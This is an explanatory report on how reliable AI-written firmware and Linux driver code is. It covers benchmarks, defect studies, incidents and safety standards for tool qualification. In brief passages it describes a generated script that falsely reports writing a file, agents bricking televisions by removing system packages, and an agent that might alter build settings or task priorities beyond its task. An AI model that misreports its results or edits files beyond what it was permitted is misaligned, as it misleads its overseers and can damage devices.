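Kernel drivers have more problems with the lifetime of objects in memory than with flash pages. One such problem, a use-after-free, occurs when code keeps using a block of memory after returning it to the system. The system may already have given the block to something else, so the code can read or overwrite unrelated data.

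In 2016, a developer used a single rule to convert seven Linux LED drivers to a newer function. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Up with the Kernel*, describe what went wrong. The old code had to remove each LED from the kernel's list explicitly. The new function does so automatically when the device it receives as an argument is detached. In simplified form, four of the converted drivers did this:

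```c
led = devm_kzalloc(child, sizeof(*led), GFP_KERNEL);
devm_led_classdev_register(parent, &led->cdev);
```

The first line allocates memory that the kernel frees when `child`, the LED device, loses its driver. The second line keeps the LED registered until `parent`, the larger chip that contains it, is detached. If an administrator removes only the LED's driver, the kernel frees the memory but keeps the LED registered. The next attempt to change the LED's brightness uses the freed memory, which could crash the machine.

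The compiler accepted the code because `child` and `parent` have the same type. Ordinary use didn't reveal the fault either, probably because people rarely remove an LED driver from a running system. The fault remained in Linux for more than four years, until a developer fixed all four drivers in 2020.

A person, not an AI, wrote the rule that produced this code, and Coccinelle, a conventional tool for changing C code, applied it. But an AI agent that updates many drivers at once could make the same mistake, because correct-looking code may not fit the lifetimes in a particular driver. When Yang and colleagues reviewed 103 AI-written driver patches that compiled but differed from the developers' own versions, they found new defects in 27.

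### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a product that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Systems went down at hospitals, banks and broadcasters, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

The update was a data file of rules for detecting attacks and contained no new program code. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, the rules could refer to 21 input values, but the code that ran them supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read that value until one of the new rules required it. The kernel code then read past the end of its list, reached invalid memory and crashed Windows.

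The same defect in an application would have crashed only that application. Falcon's driver also loads early in start-up, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help computers that crashed before they could download the correction. In many cases, someone had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

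This defect was not AI-written either. The code had been in use for months, and its tests had passed because they also accepted anything in the 21st position. An AI model that wrote both a driver and its tests could leave a similar defect undetected if it made the same wrong assumption in both.

### How studies classify these defects

Zhao and colleagues provide the most relevant breakdown for microcontroller firmware. They examined 309 tasks that agents failed with only a compiler but passed once they could interact with simulated hardware:

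- Changing the inputs exposed reversed thresholds or pin polarity in 33.0% of the tasks.
- Varied inputs exposed wrong register addresses, bit masks or scaling formulas in 27.2%.
- Agents fixed errors that appeared while the program ran, over several rounds of debugging, in 25.6%.
- Reading a display, an LED or another output besides the serial log led to the fix in 14.2%.

These shares cover only defects that the simulator helped an agent to fix. Defects that agents never found could have a different distribution.

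Silent failures also occur in embedded machine learning, where a microcontroller runs a small trained model. In *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, Morabito and Wu (2025) had language models prepare data, convert a trained model and write an Arduino program that used it with a colour sensor. They sorted the failures into 14 types, including missing libraries, undeclared sensor constants and functions that microcontrollers don't support.

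Most of the examples they give for these types produce an error message, but two other cases did not. In one, the generated program compiled but called a colour-sensor routine instead of the trained model, so it never classified anything. In the other, a data-preparation script printed a success message and gave the location of a file it had never written. The next stage failed only when it tried to open the file.

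The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which often produced code that didn't compile. Zhao and colleagues' newer agents produced code that compiled in 99.7% of their tasks, so many of the failure types that produce visible errors now matter less. Failures that produce no error still matter, and a classification built from error logs is likely to undercount them.

In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) tested FreeRTOS firmware written by models such as GPT-4 for three kinds of security problem: buffer overflows, race conditions and denial of service, which includes overloads that make a device miss its deadlines. They chose these categories before testing, so the list isn't a full record of what went wrong. In one of their tests, they sent random inputs to the emulated firmware and searched the logs for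 missed deadlines and the word "overflow". That search would miss memory errors that leave no message, which are common on small devices.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agent-written code in general, sorts 170 silent security failures into omission, inadequacy and introduction, with omission the largest group. Several of the heater's defects would fit these categories. A missing `volatile` or time limit is an omission, `volatile` without protection from interrupts is inadequate, and a partial polarity repair introduces a new fault. Omissions are hard to catch in review because there is no wrong line to notice.

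None of this shows that AI introduces a distinctive kind of defect. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) has a class for faults in how code interacts with hardware or the operating system, but concludes that the evidence is too limited to classify individual bugs reliably by AI-specific cause. The embedded studies by Zhao and colleagues, Morabito and Wu, and Abtahi and Azim have no categories for flash wear, interrupted updates or misused watchdogs. Short tests would rarely reveal such faults, so their absence from these studies does not mean that AI-written code is free of them.

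### Documented incidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reliable public account of AI-written firmware or driver code damaging devices in use, causing a recall or hurting anyone, though a few reports come close.

In October 2026, television owners began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove advertising and preinstalled apps from their sets. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *스마트TV 광고 떼는 클로드 코드 열풍…조회 620만 속 벽돌 된 TV도 나왔다* that some televisions were bricked. In the case that started the trend, a developer gave the agent the model number of a Xiaomi television. The agent found the set over Wi-Fi, removed 25 software packages and wrote a new home screen. The developer said that thousands of people did the same within two days after he published the instructions.

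These agents changed the software on finished products, and the article does not describe them writing firmware or drivers. The case is evidence that an agent with access to a device can disable it even without writing low-level code. A related tool, dumbtv, limits this risk by not modifying the system area and by providing a script that reverses every change. *'Vibe coding' is risky* (Nield, 2026) also warns that experimenting with AI on everyday devices could brick them.

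In September 2026, a firmware update cut the power to Samsung's "Bespoke AI" refrigerators in South Korea, according to TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix*. Some owners had to throw away spoiled food, 20 kg of it in one household. Samsung said it had released the update by accident during a test. Nothing in the report suggests that a model wrote the faulty code. The "AI" in the product's name refers to features such as recognising groceries.

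The lack of confirmed incidents is weak evidence of safety. Recall notices typically describe the hazard and the remedy, not who or what wrote the code. Manufacturers have little reason to volunteer that information, and they may not know it if developers didn't record which lines came from a model. Many faults in the field are also never traced to a particular line. For now, controlled tests are better evidence of how often AI-written firmware fails.

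## How often AI-written firmware and drivers fail in tests

In the largest recent test of small microcontroller programs, about 20% failed when AI agents could only compile their code, and about 11% failed when the agents could also operate simulated hardware. The best model with that access failed fewer than 2% of its tasks. Models did much worse at updating Linux drivers. All these rates depend heavily on what the testers counted as success.

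### Small programs on simulated hardware

The microcontroller figures come from a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026 with EmbedGym, their simulated hardware. Its 598 tasks include reading sensors, driving motors and sending data over Wi-Fi. The tasks are based on 117 descriptions, most of them used with all six combinations of chip and software framework: two 8-bit chips with Arduino, the ESP32-S3 with Arduino and ESP-IDF, and the nRF52840 with Arduino and Zephyr. Arduino's libraries hide most hardware details, while Zephyr and ESP-IDF, the ESP32 maker's own framework, leave more configuration to the programmer.

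An agent could take up to 100 steps and spend up to one dollar on each task, and it had no access to the tests used to grade its program. A test might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button a second later, and then check that the display shows 31, the alarm pin is high and the serial port prints the temperature. If any check failed, the agent failed the task.

Eight models attempted every task at three levels of feedback, which made 14,352 runs:

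| What the agent could use | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% |
| Compiler messages and the program's serial log | 80.8% |
| Both of these, plus control of the inputs and a view of component states | 89.1% |

With compiler messages alone, 99.7% of the programs built, but 19.9% of those failed on the simulated hardware. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst.

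The serial log added only 0.9 points because 7.1% of tasks went from failing to passing with it, while 6.1% went from passing to failing. Part of both figures may be chance, since models vary from run to run. A log can also mislead the agent. In the ultraviolet sensor example described earlier, the agent took a plausible reading of 0 as a sign that its faulty code worked.

Letting the agent change the inputs helped most with analog parts such as knobs and simple sensors. Of the analog tasks that the agent failed with compiler messages alone, it passed 29% when it had the log and 83% when it could also change the inputs. For tasks that exchange data over a network, the figures were 21% and 27%. Changing the inputs helped less there, probably because network software already writes informative messages.

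Extra time did little to make up for a lack of this access. Thirty more steps after the first successful build raised the pass rate by 4.5 points with only a compiler and by 18.2 points with full access. Without control of the hardware, pass rates stayed near 80% even when agents spent ten times what the first build cost. GPT-6 Luna with full access passed 89.0% of tasks at about 0.25 cents per task, while Grok 4.6 with only a compiler passed 89.5% at 7.5 cents per task.

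Agents with full access still failed 501 times, excluding failures caused by the test setup. In 96.8% of these failures, the agent had run the simulator and changed its inputs. Most failures occurred because the agent overlooked a visible fault or tried only normal inputs, and another 18.8% because it ran out of steps or money.

### The gap between Arduino and lower-level frameworks

Zhao and colleagues compared two frameworks on the same chip, using nearly the same tasks. With compiler messages alone, the average pass rate on the nRF52840 was 12.3 points lower with Zephyr than with Arduino, and on the ESP32-S3 it was 9.2 points lower with ESP-IDF than with Arduino. Full access to the simulator narrowed these gaps to about 5 and 6 points.

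The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for the nRF52840, with 107 tasks behind each figure:

| Model | Arduino, compiler only | Arduino, full access | Zephyr, compiler only | Zephyr, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 93% | 79% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
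| GPT-6 Luna | 68% | 76% | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | 69% | 58% | 71% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 68% | 76% | 27% | 51% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 59% | 75% | 27% | 58% |

Two models with downloadable weights, Muse Glimmer and Nemotron, account for most of the average gap. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only three points lower on Zephyr, and GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher there. Teams that must run a small model on their own computers therefore have more reason to worry about Zephyr than teams that can use the strongest commercial models.

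Agents could also find and install existing libraries for the sensors and displays, so the results measure how well agents assemble firmware from available parts. They are weaker evidence of how well agents write a driver from a datasheet when no library exists.

### How weaker checks inflate the results

Earlier benchmarks often accepted programs on weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues applied two of these older checks, then tested the accepted programs against their own hardware checks. When a program only had to compile, 29.0% to 38.7% of the accepted programs were broken, depending on the chip. When it also had to print the right debug messages, which the model itself had written, 24.9% to 37.6% were broken.

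These percentages are shares of the accepted programs, so the remaining 61% to 75% are not broken programs that the checks caught. A compile-only check accepts every broken program that compiles.

The debug-message check comes from AutoEmbed, a system that writes Arduino programs, loads them onto real boards and revises them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *AutoEmbed* that the system completed 86.5% of 355 tasks, with a coding accuracy of 95.7%. Both measures compare the program's library calls with those in a human-written solution. A call was correct if its function and parameters matched, and a task was complete if all its calls matched. A program with the wrong logic between calls could therefore pass, and a working program that used other functions could fail. When Zhao and colleagues ran AutoEmbed on their own Arduino tasks, using newer models than the original GPT-4o, 67%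 to 82% of the programs passed, depending on the model.

*EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had already moved from checking printed text to checking the simulated state of pins and components. It tested models from early 2025. The best one, DeepSeek-R1, solved 55.6% of 126 simple tasks, and no model exceeded 29.4% when porting Arduino programs to ESP-IDF. In EmbedGym, three models passed at least 90% of the ESP-IDF tasks with compiler messages as their only feedback. The tasks differ, so these numbers don't give an exact rate of progress, but the 2025 scores clearly no longer describe current models.

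### How far to trust EmbedGym's own grading

To check the simulator, Zhao and colleagues picked one passing and one failing program for each of 30 tasks and ran all 60 on real boards. The results matched the simulator's for 59 of them. The exception was the compass program mentioned earlier, which failed in simulation but seemed to work on a board with a cloned sensor.

All 30 programs that passed in simulation also worked on the boards. This is good evidence, but the sample is small enough that, at 95% confidence, up to about 10% of programs that pass in simulation could still fail on real hardware.

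GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the top score (98.2%), also wrote the benchmark's tasks, hidden tests and reference programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash reviewed them, and GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.6 made trial attempts to expose bad tests. These checks were useful. In a close study of 26 tasks, 52 of the 58 repairs on the first board were to newly written tests. But the tasks may still be easier for the model that wrote them than for others, so the ranking of the top models is less reliable than the effect of better feedback, which appeared in all eight models.

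### Control loops

Few benchmarks include feedback from the hardware that firmware controls, such as a heater whose temperature depends on what the firmware did a moment ago. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) connected firmware on an emulated ESP32 to five simulated processes, such as a tank and a pressure vessel.

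One of the five is a heated chamber much like the heater controller. The firmware must switch the heater on below 47 °C and off above 52 °C. Between 50 and 52 °C, it must switch the heater off early if the temperature is rising, because the chamber responds slowly. Code that applies only the two thresholds can overshoot the 56 °C limit and fail. The firmware must also switch the heater off when sensor data is malformed or too old.

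Seven models attempted each task three times under four kinds of feedback, 420 runs in all. The table shows the four strongest models, with passes out of 15:

| Model | One attempt, no test tools | Own tests, one submission | Told only pass or fail | Told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

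The last row suggests that a model may be able to repair a fault but not find it. The smaller hosted model, gpt-5.4-mini, passed fewer tasks when it could write its own tests. However, García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 to 50 percentage points or more, and these changes are all smaller. The pattern is more believable because it fits EmbedGym's much larger sample, where agents often tested only normal inputs. For example, an agent might check that a pump starts at the low level and stops at the high level, but not what happens between those levels or when the sensor stops sending data.

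The hardest task was a sequence for filtering and draining a tank. The firmware had to count clear readings, wait at least 400 ms before opening the drain and start again if the water became cloudy. When the agents relied on their own tests, only gpt-5.4 solved it, in two of three attempts.

This study tests only control logic. The firmware sends text such as "ACT HEATER OFF" over a serial link instead of setting a pin, so a wrong register or inverted polarity cannot cause a failure, as either could in a real device. The models are also older than most of those in EmbedGym, so newer ones would probably do better.

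### State machines and translation between operating systems

A state machine is a program structure made up of states and rules for moving between them. Heater firmware, for example, might have the states "idle", "heating" and "fault". Huang and colleagues had six models write the main loops of 80 state machines taken from open-source projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result from written requirements, scoring 0.44 out of 1.

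That score measures how closely the new code resembles the original in wording, structure and data flow. Nobody ran the code, so the score does not show that 44% of the programs worked. It could be high for a near-copy with one reversed condition, or low for a correct loop with a different layout.

In a review of 50 incorrect results, 38% did not follow the project's actual interfaces, for instance by calling a function that did not exist. Another 32% tested a condition at the wrong point. For example, one device was supposed to perform a factory reset after a connection timeout if it had never connected before, and otherwise just log a warning. The model's code moved the device into its disconnected state before checking whether this was the first connection. Because the code contained all the right parts, the mistake would be easy to miss in review.

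Huang and colleagues ran the code in their translation tasks, where models moved 610 functions from one operating system to another. GLM-4.7 had the highest average pass rate, at 78%, and four other general-purpose models scored between 70% and 75%. A model wrote about three tests for each function. These tests ran the function in isolation, so they could not reveal problems with timing or with other running tasks.

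The 17% average reported earlier for translation from Harmony to RT-Thread should be given less weight because it comes from a single function, which one of the six models translated correctly. Larger samples give steadier results. On 48 functions translated from FreeRTOS to Unix-like systems, the five general-purpose models had pass rates between 59% and 72%.

Some of the failures would matter on a device. One translation reported a timeout as a general error, so the calling code could no longer distinguish a slow response from a broken queue. Another, from Linux to Zephyr, used a Linux system call to implement a lock, although Zephyr had a suitable function.

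### Updating Linux drivers

Linux developers often change the functions that drivers call, and the drivers then need updating. For CoEvoBench (November 2026), Yang and colleagues collected 316 such updates from kernel versions 6.19 to 7.2. In 134 of them, the old driver no longer compiles with the new kernel. In the other 182, it still compiles, but good practice is to adopt a newer function. The model being tested receives the old driver and the new kernel's source, but not the patch that the kernel's developers wrote.

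Strict agreement with that patch requires identical source, an identical form inside the compiler, or proof by an analysis tool that the two versions are equivalent without extra assumptions. The results for three models were:

| Model | Old driver fails to compile: new patch compiles | Old driver fails to compile: strict agreement | Old driver still compiles: new patch compiles | Old driver still compiles: strict agreement |
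|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 79.1% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.1% | 32.8% | 76.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.4% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 2.7% |

DeepSeek's figure in the third column is low largely because it proposed no change in 109 of the 182 tasks, and an unchanged driver does not count as a patch here. Without a compiler error to show where the problem is, a model has to detect outdated code on its own. When Yang and colleagues marked the old function's location, DeepSeek's strict matches rose from 6 to 19. GPT-6.1 Sol proposed changes far more often, but its changes matched the developers' no more often.

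Claude ran with high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol with low effort, and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off. The table is therefore a poor ranking of the models and probably underestimates what GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek can do.

A patch that differs from the developer's version may still be correct, because C usually offers several ways to do the same thing. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 103 DeepSeek patches that compiled but differed from the developers' source, and accepted 49 as complete and free of new defects. Of the rest, 27 contained a new defect, 4 were incomplete and 23 missed the required change.

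Another 59 compiling patches were identical to the developers' source. Adding the patches that reviewers accepted gives a fairer estimate of the success rate, raising it from 41% to 69% where the old driver no longer compiled and from 3.3% to 9% where it did. This estimate may still be too high, since the reviewers read the patches but did not run them on hardware. Matching the developers' patch doesn't prove that a patch is correct either, because developers' own patches can be wrong, as with the four LED drivers.

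New defects are a greater concern than missed updates, which are often harmless at first because the old driver still works. In the group where the old driver still compiled, 56 of DeepSeek's patches also compiled. Of these, 16 completed the update correctly and 16 introduced a defect. For that model and kind of maintenance, a successful build was not enough to justify merging a patch.

### Comparison with application code

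The best-known benchmark for application code is SWE-bench, in which an agent must resolve a real issue from an open-source Python project and pass the project's tests. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of the issues in early results. By late 2025, the best agents resolved more than 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a selected subset, and models have improved since.

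| Test | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2025 | Resolve an issue in a Python project | The project's tests pass | Over 70% for the best agents |
| EmbedGym, compiler only | Write a small program | All hardware checks pass | 80% on average, 93% for the best model |
| EmbedGym, full access | Write a small program | All hardware checks pass | 89% on average, 98% for the best model |
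| Closed-loop tasks, own tests | Write a controller | Hidden tests and a simulated process | 93% for the best model |
| Translation between operating systems | Translate one function | About three unit tests pass | 78% for the best model |
| CoEvoBench, old driver fails to compile | Update a driver | Strict agreement with the developer's patch | 41% for the best models |
| CoEvoBench, old driver still compiles | Update a driver | Strict agreement with the developer's patch | 3.3% for the best models |

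The rows in the table can't be compared directly because the tasks differ too much in size and the models date from different times. An EmbedGym agent writes a short program from a clear description and a table of pins, while a SWE-bench agent has to find its way around a large existing project. Subtracting one row from another would make firmware seem 10 points easier than Python if EmbedGym is the benchmark, and drivers seem 67 points harder if the benchmark in the last row is used.

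Scoring methods differ just as much. SWE-bench accepts any solution that passes the tests, whereas CoEvoBench's strict score rejects correct alternatives. Security scans of generated applications differ even more, because they look for known weaknesses instead of checking whether the program does its job. A program that passes every EmbedGym check could still contain a buffer overflow.

The time needed for testing also affects how many attempts an agent gets. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for repairing Linux kernel crashes, argues that recent progress in software repair does not readily extend to kernel failures. Compiling and testing one kernel patch can take at least 30 minutes, whereas the tests of a small Python program often take seconds.

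A fair comparison would give the same models matched tasks, with equal budgets and equally strict hidden tests. For example, each model could implement one thermostat specification both as a desktop program and as firmware. No published study appears to have made such a comparison.

EmbedGym offers a partial substitute, because its models, tasks and tests stay the same while the feedback changes. Application agents can usually run their programs and vary the inputs, which resembles EmbedGym's full access. Firmware agents without a board or simulator have only the compiler. The difference between full access and compiler-only feedback averaged 9 points and ranged from about 5 to 15 points between models. This is the best available estimate of how much worse agents do on firmware when they can't run their code, at least for small tasks. It excludes any difficulty that remains once the agent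 has good access to the hardware.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Short tests cannot show how firmware behaves after months of use. A test like the temperature example above, whose last check comes after 2.5 seconds, would normally miss flash wear, slow memory leaks and the race condition that appears once in 28 hours. EmbedGym also starts timing when the application's first function begins, so that it can use the same test on every chip. It therefore does not grade what a pin does during the half second before that function runs on an ESP32-S3.

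Some safety functions are tested. García-Carrasco and colleagues test for shutdown when sensor data goes stale, and they require that a pressure vessel never pressurize with its door open. But passing a few scenarios is a much weaker standard than meeting the integrity levels of IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, and none of these benchmarks tests whether dangerous failures are as rare as those standards require. García-Carrasco and colleagues also say their five tasks do not represent areas such as storage, power management, communication software and interrupt-heavy firmware.

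The evidence also does not cover large products. The typical reference patch in CoEvoBench changes only eight lines, and each EmbedGym program does one small job. Suppose a product needs 20 functions of EmbedGym's difficulty, and failures are independent. The chance that all 20 work is about 70% at the best model's pass rate of 98.2%, about 10% at the average rate with full access (89.1%), and about 1% at the compiler-only average. Faults in how the functions interact would lower these chances, while human review and tests of the whole product would raise them.

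## Deciding how much rigour is needed and limiting the harm of a defect

A team can't tell from a benchmark failure rate of 2% or 10% whether its own program is fit to ship. A fault that garbles a telemetry message is a nuisance, while a similar fault in the over-temperature cut-off could start a fire. Safety standards therefore require a team to work out what harm each failure could do and to match the amount of checking to that harm.

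### Grading the hazards

The team begins by listing the ways the device could hurt someone, whatever the cause. ISO 26262 has an unusually explicit method for grading the entries. It formally covers only road vehicles, so its use for the heater here is an illustration. Each hazardous event gets three grades:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injury) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the dangerous situation arises. E3 typically means 1% to 10% of operating time, and E4 means more.
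- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of people would avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% would.

A table in the standard converts the grades into a level, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, meaning ordinary good practice is enough. An event with a zero in any column needs no level.

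Suppose the device is a plug-in bedroom heater:

| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater stays on too long under bedding while someone sleeps | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| Stop button fails while someone is using the heater | S2 | E4 | C1 | A |
| Heater comes on after a reset while someone is cleaning it | S1 | E2 | C2 | QM |
| Telemetry reports the wrong temperature | S0 | – | – | None |

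These grades are judgements, and small changes in the assumptions can alter them. If bedding covers the heater more than 10% of the time, the first event moves up to level D. The last row assumes that nobody relies on the telemetry. If a phone app used it to tell the owner that the heater was cold, the team would have to regrade that event.

The team grades the risk of overheating as if the heater had no cut-off. Counting the cut-off would make overheating look unlikely, so the cut-off itself would seem to need little checking.

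### Integrity levels in four standards

| Standard | Field | Levels, least to most strict | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial and general equipment | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | E to A | Effect of a failure, from none to catastrophic |
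| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | A to C | Possible injury, from none to death or serious injury |

The letters are easy to misread because A is the strictest level in DO-178C and the least strict in IEC 62304. Levels also can't be converted from one standard to another. IEC 60730-1 has a separate scheme for household controls. The heater's cut-off would probably be in its Class B, which covers software that prevents unsafe operation.

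DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at the stricter level A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check that the team has met many of these objectives, and test coverage must be more thorough.

### Which parts AI may write

None of these four standards bans AI-written code at any level, so the team has to decide where to allow it. Under ISO 26262, all the software on a chip must meet the highest level that any of it requires, unless the team shows that the less critical parts can't interfere with the critical ones. Interference can happen through shared memory, processor time or data.

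For the heater, one reasonable division is:

| Part | Level | Role of AI | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off check, temperature conversion, `heater_off`, pin set-up | C | A person writes it, or AI drafts it and a person answers for every line | Source checks, fault tests on the real board, a timing bound, independent review and, where practical, proof |
| Stop button handler | A | AI may draft it | Source checks, tests on the real board, review |
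| Heater control | QM, if the cut-off is independent of it | AI may write it | Tests over the whole temperature range and with a failed sensor, review |
| Telemetry | QM | AI may write it | Ordinary tests and review, plus evidence that it can't disturb the cut-off |
| Start-up code, build settings, interrupt priorities | C, because the cut-off depends on them | AI may propose changes | A repeat of the cut-off's tests after each change |

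The temperature conversion belongs with the cut-off because a wrong formula in the conversion would disable the cut-off, as the earlier scaling error did. Build settings are easy to overlook. An agent working on telemetry may change an optimisation setting or a task priority to make its own code run, so it shouldn't have permission to edit the files that contain these settings.

The level C code may be only a few dozen lines. An agent saves little time on so short a program, and the checks take the same effort whoever wrote it. An agent can save more time on the telemetry code, which is longer, and a defect there does less harm.

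Every safety function also needs a written requirement to check it against, such as "switch the heater off within 10 ms of a reading above 60 °C". At the car-parts maker AUMOVIO, comments in the code cite requirement numbers, and the company's AI assistant receives the full text of each requirement along with the function it has to write (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026, *Generation and Verification*).

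### How standards treat tools

Compilers, code generators and test programs can introduce a fault or fail to reveal one. Under ISO 26262, each tool gets a confidence level based on two ratings, as the chipmaker Renesas explains.

The first is tool impact. It is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Most tools are TI2, according to OneSpin's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. The other rating, tool error detection, reflects how likely the team is to prevent or catch the tool's errors:

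| Impact | Chance of catching the tool's errors | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Needed |
| TI2 | Low (TD3) | TCL3 | Needed, with the strictest methods |

Qualification means gathering evidence that the tool can be trusted for safety work. As itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains, the rule covers compilers, code generators and test tools.

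A code-writing model is clearly TI2, but its detection rating depends on how the team checks its output. If the team only compiles the code, the rating should be TD3, because about 20% of the programs that compiled in EmbedGym then failed on simulated hardware. If every line goes through effective checks suited to its level, the team can argue for TD1. The same model could therefore need qualification at one company and not at another. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analyse whole tool chains this way in *ISO 26262*, listing each tool's possible errors and the countermeasures.

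Aviation reaches a similar result by a different method. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out five levels of qualification. A tool that writes code for the most critical aircraft software needs the strictest level, while a tool that can only fail to detect an error often needs the least strict. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recognises both standards in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, although a company may propose another equally safe method.

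### Verifying the output or qualifying the model

A model may write different code each time it receives the same request. This matters little if the team verifies the code, because it ships the same file it checked. It matters much more if the team wants to skip some checks because it trusts the model.

Evidence that a tool is reliable comes from running one version of it on a sample of inputs. For a C compiler, the C standard defines which results are correct for most inputs. No comparable standard exists for requests in English, and the provider of a hosted model can change the model at any time. Fixing the model version and removing randomness could make the output repeatable, but would not ensure that it is correct.

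The models' error rates are also far too high to support a claim of fewer than one faulty function in 1,000. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours, that claim would require about 3,000 correct functions in a row, and EmbedGym's best model failed about one task in 56.

The usual advice is to treat the model as an unqualified tool and verify everything it writes. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, recommends this for aviation, together with human review and a documented link from each requirement to the code, and considers qualification under DO-330 infeasible for now. For cars, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, tested model-written driving functions in a traffic simulator and returned the results to the model for correction. They use simulation to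 remove poor code before the reviews and tests that ISO 26262 requires, not to replace them.

Fully verifying AI-written code gives up much of the possible saving from using AI. Ansys sells SCADE, a qualified tool that generates code from diagrams. The company's *Your Guide to Implementing DO-178C Standard* says SCADE users can skip detailed manual code reviews and tests that compare the diagram with the code. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows why companies might want similar certification credit for AI.

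The best argument for trying AI in this work is that people also make mistakes in it. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggested that language models might eventually automate software development and testing with more assurance than manual work provides. It made research on this a high priority, but warned that models can invent material or miss criteria. At a June 2026 workshop, Charrier asked in *AI-Based Tooling* whether an AI tool with probabilistic results could earn certification credit without human involvement.

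A compromise is to seek credit for a conventional checker that examines the model's output. The checker can have an exact specification and give the same answer every time. A model's mistake then delays the work but doesn't reach the product, provided the checker covers that kind of mistake. But for the heater's cut-off, full verification is the only defensible choice at present.

### What regulators and MISRA have said

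EASA has come closest to a general rule for AI tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the agency wrote that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026). If a safety activity relies on unverified output, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes the agency's approach and isn't binding.

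Independent checking is difficult when a coding agent tests its own work. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote the code is poorly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny, so they gave developers a separate command for checking any code at any time. In a two-week trial with nine developers, this was the most-used of the assistant's three tools. That shows the developers found it useful, but the command matched simple text patterns, and the company still needed its established checking tools.

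Under the FAA's 2024 roadmap, companies are responsible for their products and evidence "regardless of how those artifacts are created". Other work by regulators mostly concerns AI that runs inside a product. Examples are the draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, the US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The FDA appears to have published nothing specific to AI-written medical firmware, so its ordinary rules for device software apply.

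More specific guidance is being developed. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows separate work on AI-based tools in EASA's programme for 2024 to 2027. The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical products.

MISRA, a consortium that publishes coding rules for C, distinguishes AI from older code generators. Its introduction to automatic code generation, MISRA (2025), covers tools that translate diagrams into code and doesn't mention AI. According to MISRA (2025), ISO 26262 requires a back-to-back test, in which the team runs the same test cases on the diagram and the generated code and compares the results. A written request to a language model can't be run, so the team has no results to compare with the code's.

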